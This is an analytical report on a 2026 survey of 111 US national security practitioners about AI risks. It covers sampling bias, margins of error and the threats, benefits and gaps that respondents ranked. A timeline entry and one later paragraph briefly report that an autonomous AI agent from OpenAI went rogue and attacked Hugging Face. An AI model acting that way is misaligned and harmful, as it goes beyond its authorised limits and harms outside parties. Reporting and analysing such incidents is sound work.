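# The 2026 IST and Future of Life Institute Survey of National Security Practitioners on AI

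## The survey, the bodies behind it and the terms it uses

In the spring and summer of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit think tank, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners about the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the respondents serve or have served in the US government. The others are academics, technologists and private-sector experts who work closely with the government. IST asked them some 70 questions about warfare, intelligence, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and how fast AI will advance. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on extreme risks from new technologies, supported the project.

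Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues published the results on 2 September 2026 in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The survey asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and what the highest probability was that society should accept. The main finding is that, of the 56 respondents who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 percent thought the probability was at or above the highest acceptable level they had given.

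### The organizations

IST brings together policymakers, technologists and companies to work on security problems created by new technology, including ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure and the risk of nuclear war. In its press release on the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST says it was founded in 2020 but has worked on AI and national security since 2017. Before writing the survey questions, it had studied the use of AI in nuclear command systems, the warning signs that might precede a loss of human control over AI, and the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. The questionnaire covers all three. Two of the report's four authors, Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Ritika Verma, work on AI security policy at IST. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, wrote the foreword with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general.

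The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, describes its work as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies. By its own account, it is best known for the Asilomar principles on AI governance. It also publishes an AI Safety Index. In October 2025, when the survey project began, FLI publicly called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The sponsor therefore has a public position on some of the matters the survey covers. IST's policy is that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that supporters do not determine a report's conclusions. FLI's role went beyond funding, however. IST called the project a partnership, and Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, spoke at the launch of the results.

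The other two authors, Bridget Williams and Rebecca Ceppas de Castro, come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathers and studies expert forecasts. Williams trained as a doctor and leads several projects there on risks from AI. Ceppas de Castro is a data analyst with a background in physics. The institute advised on the questions before the survey opened. Its specialty probably explains why respondents had to name years and probabilities on some subjects, rather than say only whether they were worried. IST had contacts among national security officials that the institute lacked. In remarks that Mauro (2026) collected in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Williams said that the institute had found these officials very difficult to reach in the past.

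### Why ask practitioners

The case for the survey rests on an idea from international relations, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize his argument, many conflicts arise from how decision-makers perceive their surroundings, the intentions of others and the effects of their own actions, even where no real clash of interests or imbalance of power makes conflict likely. In their example, a government that sees a rival's arms buildup as a sign of aggression will feel justified in a hard response, but it will respond quite differently if it thinks the rival is arming out of insecurity.

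Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this to AI. Officials who overrate a system will rely on it where it fails, and officials who underrate one will neglect a threat or miss a useful defense. One person can make both mistakes, treating AI as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another. The researchers think these beliefs are worth studying because government policy follows from them.

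They go too far in adding that practitioners and policymakers, not the developers of AI, make the momentous decisions about how the technology is used and governed. Early in 2026, contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading AI company, broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, so a developer's terms were at issue in a military decision. Companies also decide whether to release a model. The argument from Jervis still holds, because officials make many of the decisions, but a survey of officials covers only some of the people whose beliefs matter.

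If policy follows belief, officials' beliefs are equally worth studying whether they are true or false, but this argument doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. The survey report goes further by calling the answers "a valuable source of strategic foresight", and Reiner and Shanahan write in the foreword that the community has reached a verdict and "largely gotten right" the matter. Both statements require evidence that national security practitioners judge AI well. Jervis's work provides none, and his book about misperception among decision-makers is, if anything, a reason to check their judgment.

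Reiner and Shanahan give a second motive. They cite Andy Marshall, an influential Pentagon strategist for four decades, who held that the most dangerous error is to misjudge your own institution's ability to adapt to a change already under way. This explains why so much of the questionnaire covers the government's own expertise, its speed of response and its capacity to test the systems it buys. Practitioners have direct experience of these subjects, which gives their answers an authority that their forecasts of future technology may lack.

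Other researchers had already surveyed people who build or study AI, in one case 2,778 published authors in the field. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no public data of this kind existed for the national security community. The institute made a broader claim when advertising the launch event, also titled *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). It called the project the "first unclassified survey of national security practitioners", wording that leaves open whether governments hold classified ones.

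### From launch to publication

IST announced the project on 14 October 2025 under a different name, in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025). The name alludes to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to weigh the odds that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Tkeshelashvili said in the announcement that national security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about the risks. The original plan focused on human-level and superhuman AI: when it might arrive, what good or harm it might do, whether people could lose control of it, how well different forms of governance would work, and how much risk policymakers would accept for the benefits. The finished questionnaire kept those subjects and added much about more immediate ones, such as military logistics, intelligence analysis and the defense of computer networks.

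The team wrote and refined the questions from January to March 2026, drawing on expert interviews, crisis simulations and working groups. They tested the questions on colleagues and outside experts before the survey opened. The table lists the project's dates alongside events in AI to show which events respondents could have had in mind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | IST launches the AI Risk Barometer with FLI |
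| January to March 2026 | IST develops the questions |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview |
| 30 April 2026 | The survey opens |
| 22 May 2026 | Anthropic announces an update to Project Glasswing |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 |
| 15 July 2026 | The survey closes |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
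| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible |
| 2 September 2026 | IST publishes the results |
| 26 October 2026 | IST posts an account of an expert meeting on the results |

In October, nearly two months after the report, Verma and Karlen published *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security* (2026), which describes what participants took away from a recent IST meeting on the September findings. The post concerns the same survey and contains no second round of answers.

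### What respondents had and had not seen

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. Anthropic decided against a general release.

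Project Glasswing was the company's alternative, meant to give defenders the model first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. (In October 2026 it moved the members into a broader program for security professionals.) The survey opened 23 days after the project's launch, so practitioners answering questions about AI and cyberattacks had recent evidence of how a model could help people attack or defend real software.

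Besides Anthropic's releases, the survey period included a presidential memorandum in June that directed the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and to bring the most advanced AI models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. Anyone who completed the survey in early May answered before these events. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have differed in what they had seen, but they report all the answers together, so the results reflect opinion over eleven weeks rather than on any one day.

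The largest event of the summer became public shortly after the survey closed. On 16 July Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its own models were responsible, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Tkeshelashvili has said that this and similar incidents "all happened after the survey closed". But neither company had given the exact date of the attack on Hugging Face when Fortune wrote about it on 24 July, so it is certain only that the news came after the survey closed.

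The respondents had not heard of these incidents when they answered, so their answers cannot be a reaction to the summer's events. The authors did know about the incidents when they wrote, and describe them at some length in their discussion of the findings. Tkeshelashvili's suggestion that the answers can serve as a baseline for later surveys fits the timing better.

### Terms

Two of the survey's terms describe AI that does not yet exist. An AGI-like system (from "artificial general intelligence") is a future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. An ASI-like system (from "artificial superintelligence") is one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish generality, meaning knowledge across different subjects, from intelligence, which includes expertise in particular fields and the ability to reason, adapt to new situations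 and solve complex problems. Read strictly, "all domains" would exclude a system that outdid every mathematician and programmer but stayed weak in some other field. The definition does not mention physical skill and includes no test for deciding when a system has arrived, so two respondents who named the same year may have pictured different machines.

The authors treat autonomy, the degree to which a system acts independently, as a further property that may develop separately. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent told to find weaknesses in a company's network, for instance, chooses its tools, runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next. Agents already exist and need not be AGI-like, and an AGI-like system could in principle only answer questions. A forecast of human-level AI is therefore separate from a forecast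 of AI escaping human control, even if the same people worry about both.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hazards. The survey has optional sections for specialists on nuclear weapons and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on radiological weapons. NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications, means the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders on nuclear weapons, so it covers much more than the decision to launch. Reiner and Shanahan note that policy has kept AI out of launch decisions while AI enters the sensing, warning and decision-support systems around them. A person can sensibly oppose AI in launch decisions and accept some of its uses in those surrounding systems.

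Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is particularly dangerous in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where an officer may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, and checking takes up some of that time. Keeping a human in charge does not solve the problem if that person simply approves what the screen shows.

In the survey, a red line is a use of AI that should be prohibited whatever its benefits. This is stricter than calling a use risky or in need of careful regulation. Someone who draws a red line at AI ordering a nuclear strike would oppose it even if a new system were more accurate than earlier ones.

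The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. This idea also comes from Jervis, in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the problem that steps one state takes to protect itself can make its neighbors feel less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether technology and geography favor attack or defense, and on whether anyone can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. They are hard to tell apart in Claude Mythos Preview, since the skill that finds a flaw for repair also finds it for attack. Critics doubt that anyone can specify the balance without knowing the doctrine and skill of the forces involved. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose work Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite, argue that the balance shifts with how much both sides invest and is not a fixed property of a technology. A respondent who expects AI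 to favor attackers is therefore also guessing how much defenders will spend.

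## How respondents were recruited and the answers analyzed

IST aimed for 100 respondents, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys, a response rate of about 32 percent. It approached people through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others (snowball recruitment). This produced a convenience sample, made up of people IST could reach rather than a random draw from the whole community. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they wanted people with relevant expertise and did not aim for estimates that would represent a wider population.

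### The questionnaire

Most respondents answered on the online survey platform Qualtrics, and 16 answered in an interview. IST designed the survey to take 30 to 50 minutes and offered $150 to everyone who finished. Respondents could complete it in several sittings, though IST encouraged them to do it in one.

The survey had 70-odd questions in five parts. Part A covered the respondent's career, expertise and use of AI. Part B covered general risks and benefits and had respondents forecast AI progress, and Part C covered warfare. Part D had specialist sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons, which respondents answered only if the subject matched their expertise. Part E covered governance and the trade-off between developing AI quickly and reducing its risks. Everyone completed Parts A, B, C and E.

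For most questions, respondents chose one or more answers from a list. For others, they ranked their top three, rated items on a scale, or divided 100 points of funding among six areas of technology. They could answer "unsure" or "do not have enough information" to many questions. Questions that called for a written answer were optional.

To forecast human-level AI, each respondent gave the three years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it would have arrived. In IST's example, a person who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by 2032 and sees a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2050. The three years have to be in order because the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later.

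### Who answered

Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent (about 97 people) serve or have served in the US government. Their median length of service was ten years, so the sample includes many people in mid-career. Nearly a quarter had served for 20 years or more, and the longest career was 42 years. The sample also includes former under secretaries and assistant secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff. The published figures do not separate serving officials from former ones, but Mauro reported that Williams, the co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch that many were still in government.

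Among respondents with government service, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Smaller shares had worked in Congress (17 percent), the Energy Department (13 percent), the Commerce Department (9 percent) and the FBI (6 percent). The shares add up to 182 percent, so these respondents had worked in about two of these places on average.

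IST reached a group weighted toward people who make policy in Washington. A third of the former and current officials had worked in the Executive Office of the President, which is far smaller than the Defense Department. This weighting suits a project about policymakers' beliefs but leaves most of the national security establishment thinly covered. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore overstate the sample's breadth when they call it "a cross-section of the U.S. national security establishment".

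The sample also leans toward technology. Fifty-five percent of respondents listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, 35 percent defense and weapons, 28 percent diplomacy, 16 percent cybersecurity, 16 percent intelligence, and 15 percent CBRN matters. Respondents could evidently name more than one area. Ninety-three percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some capacity, and 85 percent deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their current role.

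These figures don't fit well with the descriptions of the specialist sections. The survey report describes the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section as "mostly cybersecurity experts", but 16 percent of 111 is about 18 people, fewer than half of 42. However, the caption on the chart of expertise gives the base as respondents with government experience. If so, the description could be right, provided enough of the 14 respondents without government experience were cybersecurity experts. The same doubt applies to the chemical and biological section. The press release refers to 25 CBRN experts, but only about 17 of the 111 respondents named CBRN as an area of expertise. Some of the specialists probably know the subject from work in a neighboring field.

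### What each percentage counts

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculate each percentage from the number of people who gave a valid answer to that question, not from all 111 respondents. This is normal practice, and it avoids treating a skipped question as a "no". It also means that two percentages printed side by side can be based on very different numbers of people.

In the survey's best-known result, 61 percent of those who gave definite answers to both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. That is 34 people out of 56, or 31 percent of the full sample. The other 22 put the risk below their limit, and the remaining 55 respondents did not give definite answers to both questions. The executive summary states the base correctly, but the foreword presents the result as a finding about "a majority of respondents", and the press release from the Institute for Security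 and Technology also gives the 61 percent without its base.

News coverage also reported other subgroup percentages as if they applied to all respondents. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, described a survey of 111 people and reported that more than eight in ten respondents expected AI to improve every kind of cyber defense listed. That figure comes from the 42 people in the cybersecurity section, so it too represents 34 people. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said nearly half of respondents had served in the Defense Department. The share was 47 percent among those with government careers, but about 41 percent among all 111 respondents.

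"Unsure" counts as a valid answer on some questions. For example, the 24 percent who said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk are included in the total for that question. The comparison behind the 61 percent figure, however, leaves out people who were unsure. The survey report also gives two figures, 74 and 79 percent, for the share who think testing and evaluation would be effective against catastrophic risks. It doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure may come from a count that includes unsure respondents and the higher one from a count that excludes them.

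### Cleaning the data

Qualtrics rejected some mistakes as respondents entered them, such as a number outside the permitted range or too many choices in a ranking. After the survey closed, the team ran further checks. They decided not to contact respondents with questions and corrected only obvious mistakes.

The team found no errors when it checked the probabilities, rankings and point allocations. Seven people had chosen "unsure" or a similar option together with a definite answer, and the team kept their responses. In the forecasts that asked for three years, two respondents had entered the years in exactly the reverse order, which the team corrected. Another 17 had given years that were out of order in some other way, such as a 50 percent year earlier than the 10 percent year. For these people, the team kept only the 50 percent year, as a best guess.

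The 17 respondents are 15 percent of the sample, a large share for a group chosen for its expertise. Most people are unfamiliar with the format, so the error does not show that these respondents know little about AI. But it casts some doubt on the 50 percent years that the team kept, because a person who misread "10 percent" and "90 percent" may have misread "50 percent" as well. Publishing the median with and without those 17 answers would have shown whether keeping them affects the result.

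The rest of the analysis is descriptive and consists mostly of counts. The team also turned rankings into scores, pooled the forecasts into a single curve and used language models to help sort the written answers. They ran no significance tests and gave no margins of error for the percentages.

### Sampling error, if the sample had been random

A margin of error describes how far a result may differ from the true value solely because the sample was chosen by chance. For a percentage from a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when half the people give the answer (p = 0.5). With 111 people, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/111) ≈ 0.093, or about 9 percentage points either way.

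Smaller groups have wider margins, but halving a group's size does not double its margin, because the formula uses the square root of n. The table gives the margin for each group size in the survey.

| People answering | Widest margin | Example | Range for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 9 points | 54% expect AI to raise the risk of US-China escalation | 45–63% |
| 56 | 13 points | 61% put catastrophe risk at or above their limit | 48–74% |
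| 42 | 15 points | 57% expect AI to favor cyber attackers | 42–72% |
| 25 | 20 points | 52% think AI favors offense in chemical and biological weapons | 32–72% |

Each of these four results is a majority of the people who answered, but each range extends below 50 percent. Even with perfect random sampling, none of them would establish that most of the wider community holds the view. The margin is smaller for more lopsided results, such as the 96 percent of 111 people who agree that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, where it is about 4 points.

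### Why the real error is larger

The formula works only for a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and IST did not draw one. Someone's chance of being among the 111 depended on whether IST or an earlier respondent knew them, and then on whether they thought the survey was worth most of an hour. If either of these is related to a person's opinion of AI, the result is biased, and nobody can calculate by how much from the answers alone.

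Suppose, for example, that half of the 350 people invited were seriously worried about AI, and that they were twice as likely to reply as the other half. If the 111 completed surveys came from 74 worried people and 37 others, the results would show 67 percent worried, when the true figure among those invited was 50 percent. That 17-point error is nearly twice the margin of random error. Sending 3,500 invitations would not reduce it, because worried people would still be twice as likely to reply.

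In the foreword, Reiner and Shanahan describe the group of over 100 as "a sample size designed to ensure" that it was not overly biased in either direction. This is wrong, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. The methods chapter is more reliable on this point, and includes a warning that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue.

Snowball recruitment also causes a smaller problem. People tend to recommend colleagues who share their work and often their outlook, so two respondents from the same circle provide less information than two unconnected respondents would.

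### How the answers could lean

The most serious bias is that the survey drew people already interested in the subject. The project was publicly launched as the "AI Risk Barometer", and 93 percent of those who completed it had already worked on AI policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present that figure as a strength, and for some purposes it is, since these respondents know the subject, but it also makes them unusual. In their written comments, they broadly agree that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI. If they are right, their colleagues hold different views, and a survey of those colleagues would have produced different forecasts.

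People interested in AI are not necessarily alarmed by it, though, and those who work on AI policy include officials whose job is to get AI into service faster. The sample divided almost evenly between speed and safety, with 32 percent leaning toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Self-selection therefore probably raised the importance that respondents attach to AI and shortened their forecasts, but it is less likely to have made them more cautious. The $150 payment may have reduced this bias a little by bringing in people who would not have taken part out of interest alone.

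The order of the answer options is a lesser concern. Everyone saw the options in each list in the same order, and people answering a long survey tend to favor what they read first. Shuffling the lists would have spread that effect evenly across the options. List order is unlikely to explain a wide gap, like the one between the top-ranked threat (72 percent) and the second (51 percent), but it could more easily explain a small one. The order of the survey's sections may matter too, because respondents answered a long series of questions about risks and war before the questions on governance, which could have made caution seem more natural.

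The 16 people who were interviewed may have given more respectable answers than they would have typed in private. IST considers this unlikely to have changed the overall results much. Even if four of the 16 changed their answer to a question for this reason, the total would move by less than 4 percentage points. The interviews also brought in people who might not otherwise have finished the survey. However, the survey report's discussion of limitations does not compare the 16 with the other 95 respondents, although it could have.

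Events during the survey's eleven weeks are harder to account for. Splitting the sample by date would reveal only large shifts in opinion, because with about 55 people in each half, a shift would have to reach roughly 19 percentage points to stand out from random variation.

### The sponsor

FLI campaigns on some of the issues that the survey covers. On 22 October 2025, eight days after IST announced the project, FLI released its call for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The conditions for lifting the ban include scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), FLI published a national poll with the statement and used the results to argue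 that Americans did not want superintelligence. In February 2026, while IST was drafting its questions, FLI began a campaign for AI regulation with a budget of up to $8 million, which Hardin announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026).

An organization with these aims has an interest in evidence that officials are worried. It could influence a survey without changing any answers, through the choice of subjects, the wording, or how the project appeared to potential respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology's launch announcement quoted FLI's Hamza Chaudhry on how national security professionals "view the dangers of advanced AI". Anyone who looked up the project before deciding whether to take part would have found that phrase, and people who consider such dangers exaggerated may have been less inclined to accept.

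The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) addresses donor influence in its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, which states that IST keeps control of sponsored work and takes money only from donors who do not try to influence its research. IST also publishes its donors and audited accounts. The policy is sensible, but it is a promise, and it does not specify how much a partner may contribute to a joint project. The survey report acknowledges support from FLI and Chaudhry but does not state whether they saw the questions in advance.

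The two co-authors from the Forecasting Research Institute are a better safeguard, because they belong to neither IST nor FLI and their institute's reputation depends on sound methods. They contributed to the questions and the analysis, but IST handled recruitment, where the bias is likely to be greatest.

The published results also count in IST's favor, since they show no sign that it suppressed unwelcome answers. Most respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent, a finding of little use to a campaign against superintelligence, and a good part of the questionnaire is about the benefits of AI. IST was less careful about disclosure. Sponsorship is not among the five limitations listed in the appendix. In discussing red lines, IST cites the call for a ban on superintelligence as evidence that different communities are converging, but identifies the call as FLI's only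 in a footnote. It should have disclosed in the main text that its sponsor organized the call.

IST's strongest defense of using a convenience sample is that it was probably the only kind available. Even Williams's institute had struggled to reach these officials, and a random sample would need a list of the whole community and the cooperation of people who often cannot speak freely. These constraints justify doing the survey this way, but they do not make the percentages more accurate.

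The bias matters less when a result is more one-sided. Suppose that only half of the wider community agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The survey would find 96 percent agreement only if people who agreed were 24 times as likely to end up in the sample as people who did not, which is hard to believe. If the community were evenly split on catastrophe risk, a ratio of about 1.6 would be enough to yield 61 percent, and ordinary differences in who answers a survey about AI risk could easily produce that ratio.

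## Threats, benefits and gaps that respondents ranked highest

Seventy-two percent of respondents put hostile use among the three greatest threats AI poses to US national security. Respondents expected AI to benefit cybersecurity and intelligence most, and they most often chose speed of response as the main gap in the country's defenses against AI threats. The table gives the leading answers Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report for five questions asked of the whole sample.

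| Question | Type of answer | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from AI to US national security | Rank the top three | Adversarial misuse 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; humans gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Functions that could benefit most from AI | Select | Cybersecurity and defense 78%; intelligence analysis and early warning 73%; scientific and military innovation 34% |
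| Gaps in defending against AI threats | Select | Speed of response 59%; legal and regulatory frameworks 48%; public-private coordination 38% |
| Risks of AI in the military | Rank the top three | Decision cycles too fast for human command 62% |
| Military opportunities from AI | Select | Cyber defense and network resilience 73%; intelligence analysis and threat prediction 61% |

For the ranking questions, each percentage is the share of respondents who placed an option first, second or third. If every respondent fills all three places, the percentages add up to 300. The four leading threats total 201, so all the other threats combined would total about 99.

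### How the ranking score works

The survey report also turns rankings into an average score. A first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one, and anything lower earns nothing. The score is the total number of points divided by the number of people who answered:

score = (3 × first places + 2 × second places + third places) ÷ respondents

Suppose 100 people rank a list of threats, and a threat gets three points for each first place and one for each third. Forty put sabotage first and the other 60 leave it out of their top three, so its average score is 3 × 40 ÷ 100 = 1.2. Seventy put espionage third and 30 leave it out, so it scores 0.7. Sabotage has the higher score, but espionage has the higher top-three share, at 70 percent compared with 40. The share measures how many people worry about a threat, while the score also gives more weight to those who worry about it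 most.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues order the general threats by the share of respondents who chose each one and the military risks by a score weighted by rank, so "number one" means something different in each list. Adversarial misuse, which 72 percent chose, could have scored anywhere from 0.72 (if they all put it third) to 2.16 (if they all put it first). Disinformation, at 51 percent, could have scored from 0.51 to 1.53. These ranges overlap, so the shares alone don't prove that misuse would also lead on the score, though it probably would.

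The weights are also a convention. Counting a first place as worth three third places is reasonable, but a respondent who thinks one threat is far greater than the others cannot show that. A threat that everyone ranked fourth would score zero, the same as a threat that nobody cared about.

The survey listed its answer options in a fixed order, which could have affected the rankings. When the Pew Research Center (2019) showed people a list of personal traits in varying order and asked which ones described them, 57 percent chose whichever trait came first and 42 percent whichever came last. A 15-point effect would be enough to reverse the ranking of cybersecurity and intelligence among the benefits, or of speed and legal frameworks among the gaps. But experts ranking threats may be less easily swayed than people describing their own personalities.

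### What "adversarial misuse" covers

Adversarial misuse is a broad category that includes AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, the survey report's examples. Broad options have an advantage in a ranking because people can choose them for different reasons. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 would put AI-enabled biological weapons in their top three and 45 would put AI-enabled cyber weapons there, including 18 who would name both. An option combining the two would get 72 percent (45 + 45 − 18), but if they were listed separately, each would get 45 percent and rank below an option with 51 percent.

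These numbers are invented, and the real split could be quite different. But in a series of experiments, Tannenbaum and co-authors found that how a menu groups its options affects which one people pick, even when they pick only one. Grouping could also have lowered the share of respondents who chose adversarial misuse. A danger with its own line on the list is easier to notice than one inside a larger category, so separate entries for biological and cyber weapons might together have attracted more than 72 percent of respondents.

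The threats on the list also overlap. A foreign government that floods social media with AI-written propaganda is both misusing AI and spreading automated disinformation, so a respondent who worried about this could have chosen either option, or both. Someone who feared hackers tampering with an American AI system could have chosen misuse or the option on security flaws. The ranking is therefore good evidence that respondents' most widely shared worry is what hostile people will do with AI, but it doesn't reliably show which hostile use worries them most. Only the specialist sections included separate questions about that.

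In discussing the top threat, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that respondents were concerned about hostile AI eroding US technological superiority. This is different from the fear of a terrorist with an engineered virus. It was a separate option in the question on military risks, where it ranked third, so it should not count as an explanation of the 72 percent.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents ranked humans gradually ceding agency among their top three threats. The fear is that people will hand one decision after another to AI until they have little say left, which could happen without any enemy. This threat tied with security flaws in AI systems, a far more conventional concern for this community. Although it came well behind misuse, respondents evidently do not regard the slow loss of human control as a fringe subject.

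### Benefits and where the money should go

Cybersecurity led the list of benefits, but that option was also broad. It combined cybersecurity with "defense capabilities", so someone thinking of missile defense could have selected it. Cybersecurity would still have come at or near the top with narrower wording, since 73 percent selected cyber defense and network resilience in the question on military opportunities. Intelligence analysis came second in both questions, with 73 percent for benefits and 61 percent for military opportunities.

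Both results are plausible given what AI already did well in the spring of 2026. Three weeks before the survey opened, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview's success at finding software flaws, and much intelligence work involves sorting through more material than analysts can read. The announcement may have raised the figure for cybersecurity, but there is no earlier round of the survey to compare it with.

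Respondents were much less decisive about funding. IST asked them to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology: software and cybersecurity, biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, sensors, and autonomous weapons. An even split would give each about 17 points. Software and cybersecurity received 22 on average, and the averages for the other five were all within two points of an even share. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also checked individual answers and found that most respondents had spread their points over nearly all six, so the similar averages were not mainly the result of opposite preferences cancelling out.

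Respondents may have given something to every item because they deliberately favored a balanced portfolio, or because doing so took less thought than defending a zero. Some may also expect great benefits from AI in cybersecurity but think public money would do more good elsewhere, for instance because companies already pay for cyber tools. The 78 percent who selected cybersecurity as a leading benefit were not asking the government to put most of its AI budget there.

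### Gaps in defense

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the three leading gaps as institutional rather than technical. This is clearly right for public-private coordination, but speed of response is harder to classify. An agency may respond slowly because officials need three approvals before they can act, because buying new software takes years, or because it has no tool that can detect an automated attack within seconds. The first two causes are institutional and the third is at least partly technical, but respondents concerned about any of them would have selected the same option.

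The survey report interprets the answer mainly as a problem of adoption. It compares the gap with the Pentagon's "valley of death", the stage between a promising prototype and equipment that troops can use. Projects have stalled at this stage through several earlier waves of technology. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy similarly states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Faster procurement would help defenders who lack the right tools, but it would do little for those who have them and must wait for permission to use them.

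Cybersecurity Dive led its coverage with speed and legal frameworks as the biggest impediments to dealing with AI threats. "Legal frameworks" is also ambiguous. One official might want laws that require AI companies to test their models, another might want wider legal authority to disrupt foreign hackers, and a third might want fewer rules on how agencies buy and use AI. All three could reasonably call the legal framework a gap. The 48 percent figure therefore shows dissatisfaction with current law but doesn't show which changes respondents want.

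### Decisions at machine speed

Respondents were most concerned that military AI would make decision cycles (the time a military takes to notice something, decide what to do about it and act) too fast for human commanders to keep up with. Autonomous weapons that make the final decision to kill without human authorization had the second-highest average score, followed by the loss of US technological superiority to an adversary's AI. Respondents also worried about swarms of enemy drones or other autonomous systems overwhelming American defenses, and about software failures causing unintended escalation.

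Three of these five dangers could arise from the US military's own systems: runaway decision cycles, lethal autonomy and software failure. In the general ranking, hostile use by others came first. The difference is partly due to the question, which was about integrating AI into the military and so directed attention to American systems. Still, the same list included foreign threats, and respondents ranked two dangers of automation above them.

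Nearly all respondents saw both benefits and risks in AI. Only 2 percent said that it offered the military no significant opportunities, and no one ranked "no concerns" among their top three risks. Besides cyber defense and intelligence, respondents saw promise in better logistics and faster development of new equipment.

Respondents think the country responds too slowly to AI threats, yet they also fear AI that acts faster than commanders can follow. Both concerns are sound, but responding faster, the obvious remedy for the first, can cause the second. If an attack on a network unfolds in seconds, defenders may have to let software respond without waiting for a person. The risk is modest when the software disconnects an infected computer, which an administrator can reconnect an hour later, but far greater when the response could kill people or lead another government to think it is under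 attack. A recommendation to respond faster is therefore incomplete without some account of which decisions machines can safely make.

### Information operations

IST asked how serious a threat hostile information operations with AI pose to decisions by national leaders. Seventeen percent of respondents called the threat critical and another 34 percent called it high, for a total of 51 percent. Eight percent called it low and 10 percent were unsure, which leaves about 31 percent for a moderate threat. (The 51 percent who ranked disinformation among the top threats were answering a different question, so the match is a coincidence.)

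When respondents ranked specific dangers, 60 percent named AI systems that generate influence campaigns by themselves and adapt them too fast for anyone to counter. Fifty-five percent named fake intelligence products that sway policy during a crisis. The third danger was intelligence agencies losing confidence in their own intercepted signals and imagery. All three had similar average rankings, so their order means little.

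An incident in July 2026 illustrates the third danger. Google briefly offered a tool in Google Earth that let anyone fabricate satellite images. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that within a day, fake images were circulating of fires on Kharg Island, the site of Iran's main oil terminal. An analyst who knows that such fakes exist has to check real images as well, and during a crisis there may not be enough time.

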